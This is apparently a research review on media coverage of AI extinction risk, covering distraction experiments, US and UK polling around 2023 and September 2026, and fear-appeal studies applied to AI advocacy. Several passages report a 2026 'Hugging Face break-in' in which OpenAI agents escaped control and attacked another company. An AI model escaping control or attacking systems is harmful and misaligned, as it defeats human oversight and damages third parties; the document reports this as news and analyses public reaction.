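| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
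| Likelihood, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They don't appear to have drawn concern away from immediate harms, since that should have made most of the last seven rows negative, and six are positive. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also made people think AI significantly more capable of causing immediate harm. Perhaps reading that AI might end the world makes it easier to believe that AI could also take jobs.

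Supporters of the distraction argument can point to the second experiment, where people who saw the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened (−0.42). This result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. It also makes some psychological sense, because a biased hiring program may seem minor compared with everyone dying.

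The third experiment didn't find the same drop. Its published figures imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. But it wasn't an exact repeat of the second experiment, in which half of the participants were British and each rated only one statement of each kind. The third used American participants, who rated all the statements. The article's title is therefore a bit firmer than its results, and so is the claim in its discussion that extinction stories do not reduce concern for immediate harms. At the end of their results, Hoes and Gilardi more carefully report no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

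People in all the groups also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and considered AI more capable of causing them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present problems, though this wording leaves open that it sometimes is.

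The experiments also measured only the immediate reaction to five headlines read in one sitting, whereas in September 2026 extinction was in the news for weeks. Concern about present harms might hold steady after a few minutes of alarming coverage but fade over a month. It might equally grow if the same readers kept seeing stories about job losses.

### Newsroom space, legislators' time and blame

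A participant who rates each harm separately can give both extinction and job losses a 9, but an editor with one free slot on the front page has to choose one story. If Coxon gets the slot, a data centre investigation has to wait, even if readers remain just as worried about data centres. And if agenda-setting works as McCombs and Shaw thought, people who stop seeing stories about data centres may eventually rank them lower among the country's problems.

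*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, draws the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open its effect on institutions, funding and regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook harms that researchers have already documented.

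Articles also have limited space, so a reporter who quotes Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton may have no room for someone who studies wrongful arrests. That would add to the problem Emily Bender described in Prospect, that journalists pass over critics from outside the industry.

But the amount of AI coverage isn't fixed. It grew about sixfold after ChatGPT's release on the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, so an extra story about extinction may have replaced one unrelated to AI. Extinction stories can also prompt coverage of other harms. Articles in The Nation and the Los Angeles Times both use Coxon's warning to introduce harms that they say it obscures. Without his warning, The Nation might not have returned that month to a 2024 report on Lavender.

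The evidence on legislators is similarly mixed. The Contrarian criticises the panic but concedes that it got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, and mentions a stalled bipartisan safety bill and new action by states and cities. After the wave of extinction warnings in the spring of 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park a few days later, focused much more on catastrophic risks. Its organisers thought other international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and job losses, which is sensible unless those bodies neglect these problems, in which case the summit is a good example of distraction.

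A researcher could test the claim about newsrooms by counting published stories about data centres and facial recognition at the same outlets in the month before and the month after Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. His reasons had little to do with how many such stories editors had planned. The number of stories would matter more than their share of AI coverage, because the share would fall even if editors dropped nothing and only added pieces about extinction. If the number fell, and didn't fall in the same weeks of the previous year, Lennard would have good evidence for her argument. The same method would work for parliamentary questions and committee hearings.

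The Contrarian's claim about blame needs a different test, because Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask who was responsible for the harms. A researcher could randomly assign readers to one of two accurate accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, one about agents that escaped and the other about a company that failed to contain them. If those who read about the escape were less likely to want OpenAI to pay for the damage, that would support The Contrarian's claim, even if both groups were equally alarmed.

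## Public opinion before and after waves of alarming coverage

Experiments measure the effect of a few minutes of alarming coverage on people who agree to read it. Americans saw weeks of such coverage in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026, and pollsters asked them about AI before and after both periods.

The polls moved less than some headlines about them suggest. When YouGov repeated a question about human extinction six months after the 2023 warnings, worry was slightly lower. After the September 2026 warnings, answers to two questions that pollsters had also asked earlier in the year shifted by 3 points or less, in opposite directions. Liberals have become much more worried since 2023, but at least some of that change probably came before September.

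### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most powerful projects for six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Hinton left Google in May, and at the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These events followed the public release of ChatGPT, about four months before the letter, rather than an accident.

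On 3 April, soon after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked again that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing site, reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published two more results.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
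| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not stated | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The fall from 46% to 43% is probably real, because with samples as large as the first two, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2.3 points. The Center for AI Safety's statement doesn't seem to have left Americans more worried about extinction by November, though worry might have fallen further without it.

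The coverage may still have had a temporary effect, because these polls would have missed concern that shot up in June and faded by the autumn. The April poll was also not a true baseline, since the pause letter was already in the news. Its extinction question came third, after two others that may have made people more worried. Even then, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did.

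The later rows are a reason not to read too much into any single rise. Concern rose 6 points between March and June 2025, when no open letter was as prominent as those of 2023.

Polling in Britain gives more support to the idea that the warnings had an effect. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the share who picked robots or AI was 10 points higher in 2023 than in February 2022. YouGov linked the rise to the Center for AI Safety's statement and the headlines about it. But ChatGPT was released between the two polls, so the rise could instead reflect millions of people trying a chatbot.

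General unease about AI also rose in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. The letters may have contributed, but so may ChatGPT and the sixfold growth in AI coverage, most of which wasn't about extinction. Researchers also dispute whether the warnings got anyone to act.

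### September 2026

The second wave did follow an accident, the Hugging Face break-in in July. Detailed reports on it came out in late August, and Coxon resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first major stage of building a language model.

SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) chronicles what followed. On 9 September Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported Coxon with his estimate of more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe. The Guardian ran an analysis the same day that included both sceptics and believers, and Hinton appeared on Newsnight. On 12 September Vox published an article headed "The week the AI freakout went mainstream".

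That day Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued for slowing the growth in AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk endorsed it.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents had followed the story of AI companies calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Writing in Prospect, Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's posts had made such an impact when Stephen Hawking and others had said much the same for years. He guessed that the posts were a final straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing.

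### Why 53%, 63% and 73% are not a trend

SmarterArticles claims that public belief in the danger "rose on cue" that September. It cites a Yahoo/YouGov survey from October 2025, in which 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and a Politico poll from the week after Coxon resigned, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned. The figures rise from one poll to the next, but each poll measured something different.

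The line disappears when other polls are added. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey for The Argument, an American magazine, from three months before the wave. The table also includes an October poll from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a review of recent surveys. The dates and sample for Quinnipiac's poll come from *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, a summary of agency reports by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese site. Only the questions in quotation marks are word for word.

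| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
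| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society | 39% negative |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

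In date order, the first three polls found 53%, 27% and 63%. The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures probably don't show that the share of people who expected AI to destroy humanity roughly halved over the winter and then more than doubled by September.

A woman who consistently thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone would tell Yahoo that it wasn't likely. She might tell Politico that the risk was moderate, because a 5% chance of everyone dying doesn't feel small. She would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned. If everybody thought as she does, the three polls would show alarm rising from 0% to 100% without anyone becoming more alarmed.

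The answer options also affect the results. Politico offered "moderate" as the middle of five levels of risk, and unsure people tend to choose the middle. Without the 26% who chose "moderate", the 63% falls to 37%. Another 15% chose a very small risk and 7% none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* ("Politico poll showed Americans' fears about artificial intelligence"). Quinnipiac's question has no middle option, but the hedges "could" and "potentially" make it easy to agree with.

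Answers to policy questions also depend on the choices offered. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some of Politico's 48% would presumably have chosen "slow down" if the poll had offered it.

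Pollsters also recruit respondents differently. Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers, while YouGov draws on a panel that anyone can join. Roser left such opt-in polls out of his review because they can be very inaccurate. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. YouGov weights its samples to match the population, and nothing suggests an error of that size in its AI polls. Still, a 10-point difference between an opt-in poll and a random one could come entirely from who answered.

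Quinnipiac's 73% result is good evidence that most Americans will express some concern about AI and human survival when asked. It doesn't show how many would have said so in August, because Quinnipiac published no comparable figure for that month.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

Comparing opinion before and after a wave of coverage requires asking the same question both times, as Reuters/Ipsos polls do. The share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, the highest figure since the series began in March.

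Suppose the August sample was the same size as September's, at 1,277. The margin of error on the difference is then

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The rise was 3 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people each time for a 3-point rise to only just clear the margin.

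In September, half the respondents had no opinion or gave no answer, and only 11% thought AI's impact was positive. Coverage could therefore have swayed many undecided people, but within two weeks it had persuaded few of them, if any.

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives moved the other way, from 55% in March to 53% in late September. The margin of error on that difference is nearly 5 points after allowing for Quinnipiac's weighting, so the result is also consistent with no change, though not easily with a big rise.

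But both questions are about AI's effects in general, whereas Coxon's warning was about extinction. Someone could read the warning, become frightened of superintelligence, and still expect AI to help with everyday tasks such as filing taxes.

YouGov repeated its extinction question in September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is the best evidence that fear of extinction has grown in part of the public. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found a similar division, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

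But the two polls that asked the extinction question were three years apart, and there are signs that Democrats' and Republicans' views had diverged before Coxon resigned. Between 2023 and Pew's latest survey, in June, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% to 63%, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. These changes offset each other, so the national figure was 52% in both years. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans worried that some technology would end the human race.

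Politico's poll found a smaller gap. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which fits the description in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) of a fear that both sides share. But 61% of people who voted for the right in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 72% of those who voted for the left, and the two sides were 14 points apart on whether to pause development.

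None of these polls tests for agenda-setting, though Jain's survey includes the right question. In June, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and even among those who thought extinction was likely, almost nobody did. A rise to 15% in October would be good evidence of agenda-setting even if belief in extinction hadn't changed, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the survey.

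### Telling coverage apart from events

Even a clear rise in public worry in September would not prove that journalists caused it. An OpenAI system had in fact broken into another company, and the head of Anthropic did want to slow down. People who became more worried when they learned this may have been reacting to the events themselves rather than to how journalists covered them.

Opinion was also becoming more negative before the wave. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% to 47%, or about 2 points a month. At that pace, a 3-point rise from August to September 2026 is roughly what one would expect even if Coxon had not left his job. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had also fallen, from 31% in 2025 to 27%.

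Almost nobody saw the Hugging Face break-in firsthand, so the public was reacting only to the reporting. Data could show whether the amount and tone of that reporting affected public opinion, beyond the effect of the facts.

The gap of about eight weeks between the break-in and Coxon's resignation would help separate the effect of the accident from that of the warnings. If a pollster had asked the same question every day from early July, a jump in late July would point to the accident, while a jump after 8 September would point to the warnings, since the first days of the September wave brought no new accident. Weekly counts of searches for phrases such as "AI extinction" would show when people became interested, but not whether they took the claim seriously.

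Another approach would be for Reuters/Ipsos to compare the 69% who had followed the slowdown news with everyone else. If, for example, negative views rose by 5 points among those who followed it and by 1 point among the rest, the coverage might explain the extra 4 points. But people who follow AI news might have been growing more worried anyway. To check, a pollster would survey the same people several times, which Pew and Ipsos can do because they keep standing panels.

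Differences between countries would be useful for the same reason. Politico's pollsters questioned 12,407 people in six countries, and 72news.ru's figures show about 50% in Britain and Canada taking the cautious side, close to the American result. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in Britain that week. But similar levels in September don't show that opinion moved by similar amounts. Polls from August and September in a country where the press largely ignored Coxon would be more useful than another survey of the United States. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only a single point in time.

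### What politicians and companies did

Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Park summit came within months of the first wave, but ChatGPT would have led many lawmakers to discuss regulation anyway.

The order of events is clearer in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause frontier development on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so coverage of him could not have prompted it. The bill's penalties are based on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. When Sanders and Casar formally unveiled it on 23 September, their audience was far more attentive than they could have expected three weeks earlier.

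Sanders also shared a forum in Washington on 15 September with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, who agrees with him about little else. In a video that Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted at length, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. He began from the fact that "the people building this technology are concerned about the loss of human control". That comes close to crediting the insiders' warnings, but not the reporters from whom he, like most people, probably learned of them.

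The coverage also provoked resistance. When reporters asked President Trump about extinction on 11 September, he said his only concern was losing the race to build AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that wouldn't happen, and he was soon calling those fears a hoax. If Republican voters follow him, the September wave could harden one party against the warnings. The Republican-controlled House was in recess until November, so quick legislation was unlikely in any case, despite 86% support in Quinnipiac's poll for making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

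Companies moved faster. Blaze Media reported that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted Amodei's essay. The timing fits, since the essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, but Amodei had other reasons to write it. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face. Altman promised to match the first of Anthropic's commitments. He also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 because of safety questions, according to a report on the Politico poll in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

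Politicians and chief executives rarely admit to acting because of headlines, so their silence about the press proves little. Their earlier records would be more informative. If Van Hollen was already asking for mandatory testing in the spring, the September coverage gave him an audience but didn't change his position. If he had never mentioned it before 8 September, advocates would have a better case that the coverage changed his mind. The same check would work for Amodei, whose company had for years published its views on whether to slow down. Kommersant also points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to build AI more slowly, American antitrust law may treat that as collusion, an obstacle that coverage cannot remove.

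## What moves people from worry to action

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but few voters named it among their top issues when asked in June 2026. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a similar gap between public opinion and law. It cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if development slowed, and criticizes federal policy for clearing barriers for the industry instead.

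Advocates need some of these worried people to call a legislator, join a campaign or vote differently. Most of the research on turning fear into action comes from health, where doctors have long struggled to get smokers to quit even when they know that smoking kills. It shows that frightening messages usually help a little, and help more when they also tell people what they can do about the danger. Studies of AI messages suggest roughly the same, but they measure what people say rather than what they do. Someone who fears AI also has fewer obvious ways to act than someone who fears lung cancer.

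### Judging the threat, then the remedy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change people's attitudes or behaviour. Early theories could explain why frightening messages often worked, but not why some had the opposite effect. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both.

Suppose a smoker reads a leaflet about lung cancer. According to the model, he first judges the threat, asking how bad the disease is (severity) and how likely he is to get it (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, he never considers the leaflet's advice.

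If the threat seems large, he becomes afraid and asks whether quitting would protect him (response efficacy) and whether he could manage it (self-efficacy). If he answers yes to both, he tries to control the danger by quitting. If he thinks quitting is pointless or beyond him, he tries to control the fear instead. He may avoid the subject, decide that the risk is exaggerated, or get angry with whoever wrote the leaflet.

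The threat therefore determines whether people respond, and efficacy determines how they respond. The Communication Initiative gives the example of an anti-smoking advertisement that presents a threat but no remedy, and expects it to work on non-smokers and fail on smokers. A non-smoker can avoid the danger by not starting, but a scarier version of the advertisement could make things worse for a smoker who doubts he can quit.

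A teacher who hears Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is more like the smoker. She may believe him, but she can't inspect Anthropic's models or stop OpenAI from training its next one. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary of the theory, says that when people can do nothing about a risk, they distance themselves from it emotionally or deny it. The teacher might decide that AI companies are just hyping their products.

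She might also have good reasons for thinking so, and advocates should be wary of a theory that lets them explain away disagreement as fear. They might be able to use the model to tell fear from disagreement. If the teacher is suppressing her fear, learning about a law that would probably work should make her more willing to accept that the danger is real, but it won't change her mind about Hubinger's estimate if she simply thinks he is wrong.

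### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who got a frightening message with people who got a milder message, a neutral one or none. Averaged over attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the more frightening messages were more effective by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that about 58% of the time, a randomly chosen person who got the more frightening message would have moved further in the intended direction than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

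The fear-based messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, such as a line saying that exercise prevents heart attacks or is easy to start. Messages without one were weaker, but on average they didn't backfire. This contradicts the strongest warning people draw from models like Witte's, that fear without a remedy does harm.

Individual experiments have given conflicting results on whether a threat works better with an efficacy statement. In one on bulimia, the threat had an effect of +1.40 standard deviations when the message included an efficacy statement and −0.60 when it didn't, as Witte would predict. In another, on exercise, the threat had an effect of +1.22 with two kinds of efficacy statement and +1.42 with none. Each comparison involved 22 people in the first experiment and 40 in the second, so neither result means much alone.

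The finding about backfiring is less reassuring for AI than it looks. A leaflet on lung cancer can leave out the remedy because everyone already knows that not smoking helps, but many readers of an article about superintelligence won't be able to think of a remedy on their own.

A more encouraging finding for advocates is that fear appeals worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for things people have to keep doing, such as exercising. If that holds for AI, a frightening article could be quite good at getting people to sign a petition but less good at getting them to attend meetings for a year.

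In Medical Xpress (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the effect small, recommended against relying on fear alone, and said that training people in the skills they need would work better in most situations. The participants were also young, with an average age of about 23. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear, so the participants' level of fear in most studies is unknown.

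Researchers still argue about Tannenbaum and colleagues' result. The University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts it with a 2013 meta-analysis of just six studies, in which a threat had only a limited effect, and only when people felt able to change. Tannenbaum and colleagues also claimed that nobody had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but that claim is about averages, and individual appeals can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show why vaccination matters, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

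There is much less evidence on what people do than on what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that frightening messages affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. It compared a tetanus flipchart that included a fear appeal with one that didn't, and found no difference in how many people had the injection.

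### Fear and hope in articles about AI

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, ran a rare experiment comparing frightening and hopeful articles about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles, all of which explained that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

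The fear article did the most to make people think AI was dangerous. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 of 300 people compared with 6 of 300. The mixed article came second and the hope article third. The fear article's lead would probably have been larger if readers hadn't found it less credible.

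She then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so they don't establish the claim, in an automatic summary posted under her results, that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". With about 300 people in each group, a gap of less than roughly 0.16 standard deviations would not have been significant, so hope may have a small advantage or none.

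Johanna's analysis of why the articles worked fits Witte's model fairly well. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, as did people who thought regulation would be effective. The hope article was better at convincing readers that it would be. This evidence is weaker, though, because she randomized the articles and not the beliefs. Some participants may have said that regulation works because they already wanted it.

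The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more fearful tended to support a pause more, and those who felt more hopeful supported it less. The link with hope makes sense, because someone who has read that researchers are making good progress on the risks has less reason to want a pause.

The fear and hope articles also made people more likely to say they would read about the risks or bring them up in conversation in the next six months. These effects were small, and nobody checked whether the conversations happened.

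Johanna called the work "highly imperfect". It was her first study of this kind, she had one summer to write it, and she said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that she used only one article for each emotion, so better writing, rather than hope, could explain the hope article's results.

Her hope article is close to what journalists call constructive journalism, which covers attempts to solve a problem along with the problem. In the experiment, readers who got the hopeful version supported regulation at least as much as those who got the frightening one. That result could give an editor some reassurance, but the experiment would be less reassuring to an advocate who wants a pause.

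Health research offers only a loose parallel. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, which found that messages about the benefits of protecting yourself from disease were more persuasive than messages about the disadvantages of not doing so. But people can get the benefit described on a vaccination poster by getting vaccinated, while readers of a hopeful article about an AI bill will get the benefit it describes only if Congress passes the bill.

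### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should start with the risks to jobs and children, because three years of publicity for warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement.

A study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times, alongside different messages.

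On average, messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked worst or second worst for most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it says extinction did worst "across all demographics".

This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them important, but without a control group it can't show whether any of them works. A message about extinction could rank last here and still make people more likely to act than no message would.

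People in the study picked messages on a screen; nobody signed a petition or contacted a representative. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of the paper, says the evidence shows that jobs and children have "the highest potential to mobilize people", but the paper itself includes a good reason not to equate choosing a message with being mobilized by it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. A worker who sincerely chose the message about jobs every time might therefore sign up for a course in data analysis rather than call Congress.

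The paper's explanation of why extinction did poorly is also doubtful. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, and suggest that most of the public will dismiss a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They admit they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several of the theory's predictions on health messages, 89 of which used the word "death", and found support for none of the predictions. Those predictions weren't identical to the claim about AI, but they were close enough to make the theory a weak basis for avoiding the subject.

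Their other explanation, that people respond to dangers they can picture happening to them, has more support. Google searches for "AI regulation" were near zero for years, even after the extinction warnings of 2023. They rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. People make these searches without a researcher asking them to, but searching is a small act, and the paper says that searches fluctuate with the news.

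Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They say they already worry about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to do badly. But the foundation had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a survey that June, so the test could also confirm a strategy it favoured.

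### Before and after Hugging Face

The messages in that test came before the public had seen a dramatic case of AI agents escaping control. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, covers two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and in August 2026, as details of the Hugging Face break-in were coming out. The firm ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which lines they like.

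In the first round, the script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious says that dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

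This result fits the idea that people need something they can picture. Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that nuclear war was easier to campaign about than AI because everyone had seen photographs of Hiroshima. The break-in is a much smaller event, but it may have given AI campaigners a real example. If so, the low ranking of extinction messages in October 2025 may already be out of date.

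The evidence is thin, however. Engagious doesn't say who paid for the tests, how many people took part or what the scores were. Between rounds, it also dropped a claim that AI is making people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them, and added a line acknowledging that the risks sound like Hollywood. Any of these changes could have made the second script more persuasive. Engagious recommends describing present harms first, then the break-in, then catastrophe and finally regulation, but it doesn't report testing any other order.

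In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script, including a "kill switch" and government tests of AI systems, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Frightening them further might make them care more about the policies, but it wasn't necessary for their support.

Many of them lacked confidence that regulation would work. Conservatives distrusted the bureaucracy that would run it, and some conservative men thought China would ignore any limits. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". In Witte's terms, these are doubts about response efficacy, and more detail about the break-in would not answer them.

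A better message might name who is responsible, what choice they are making, what is at stake and what should be done. *UK Compass* used dials to test five policy messages about AI in Britain, and found that the strongest named all four. Like the American tests, these tests measured how persuasive listeners found the messages.

### Sharing a warning and planting a tree

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) measured something closer to action. The experiment tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The control group read a literary passage.

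Participants then said whether they believed climate change was a serious threat, supported policies such as carbon taxes, and would share a fact on social media about meat, dairy and emissions. Finally, they could choose to do a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight, and planted 333,333 trees in total.

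The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other 10. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who already had doubts about climate change.

People who feel that a problem is hopeless may think there is no point in planting a tree, which would fit Witte's model. Or some participants may have run out of patience, since the messages and exercises that reduced tree planting took the longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other approaches increased tree planting, including one about scientific consensus. The doom message did not, and some of the negative effects remained.

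Before that adjustment, none of the 11 did better than the literary passage. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people their carbon footprint also didn't change what they did, even though major environmental organizations recommend it.

The climate study's result on sharing is probably the one that applies best to AI. Sharing a post about extinction takes as little effort as sharing one about emissions, so a frightening article may spread widely among people who do nothing else. The warning about doubters also seems relevant, especially since President Trump began calling fears of AI a hoax. But nearly everyone in the climate study already believed in the danger, with an average score of almost 86 out of 100. Opinion on AI is less settled, and a first alarming story could have more effect on someone who is undecided.

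The tree result is harder to apply because a few minutes of tedious looking through numbers reliably produces a tree, while nothing a person can do in a few minutes reliably makes AI safer.

### What a worried person can do about AI

The closest option is political action. Most people can phone a legislator's office, so self-efficacy isn't much of an obstacle. They are more likely to doubt that the call will matter, because it will be one of thousands, the law may never pass, and even a law that passes may not stop a company in another country.

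A message can address that doubt by pointing to cases where public pressure worked. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. In the climate experiment, telling people about successful collective action increased their support for climate policy but didn't get them to plant more trees. Any claim that action on AI can work would also have to be true, because telling readers that one phone call will save humanity would mislead them as much as an exaggerated headline.

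The difference between supporting a policy and making it a priority matters here too. Quinnipiac had already found overwhelming support for independent safety standards, so another message that raises support can do little to help. A message that persuaded one supporter in 50 to call Congress could matter much more, though its effect would barely show up in an opinion survey.

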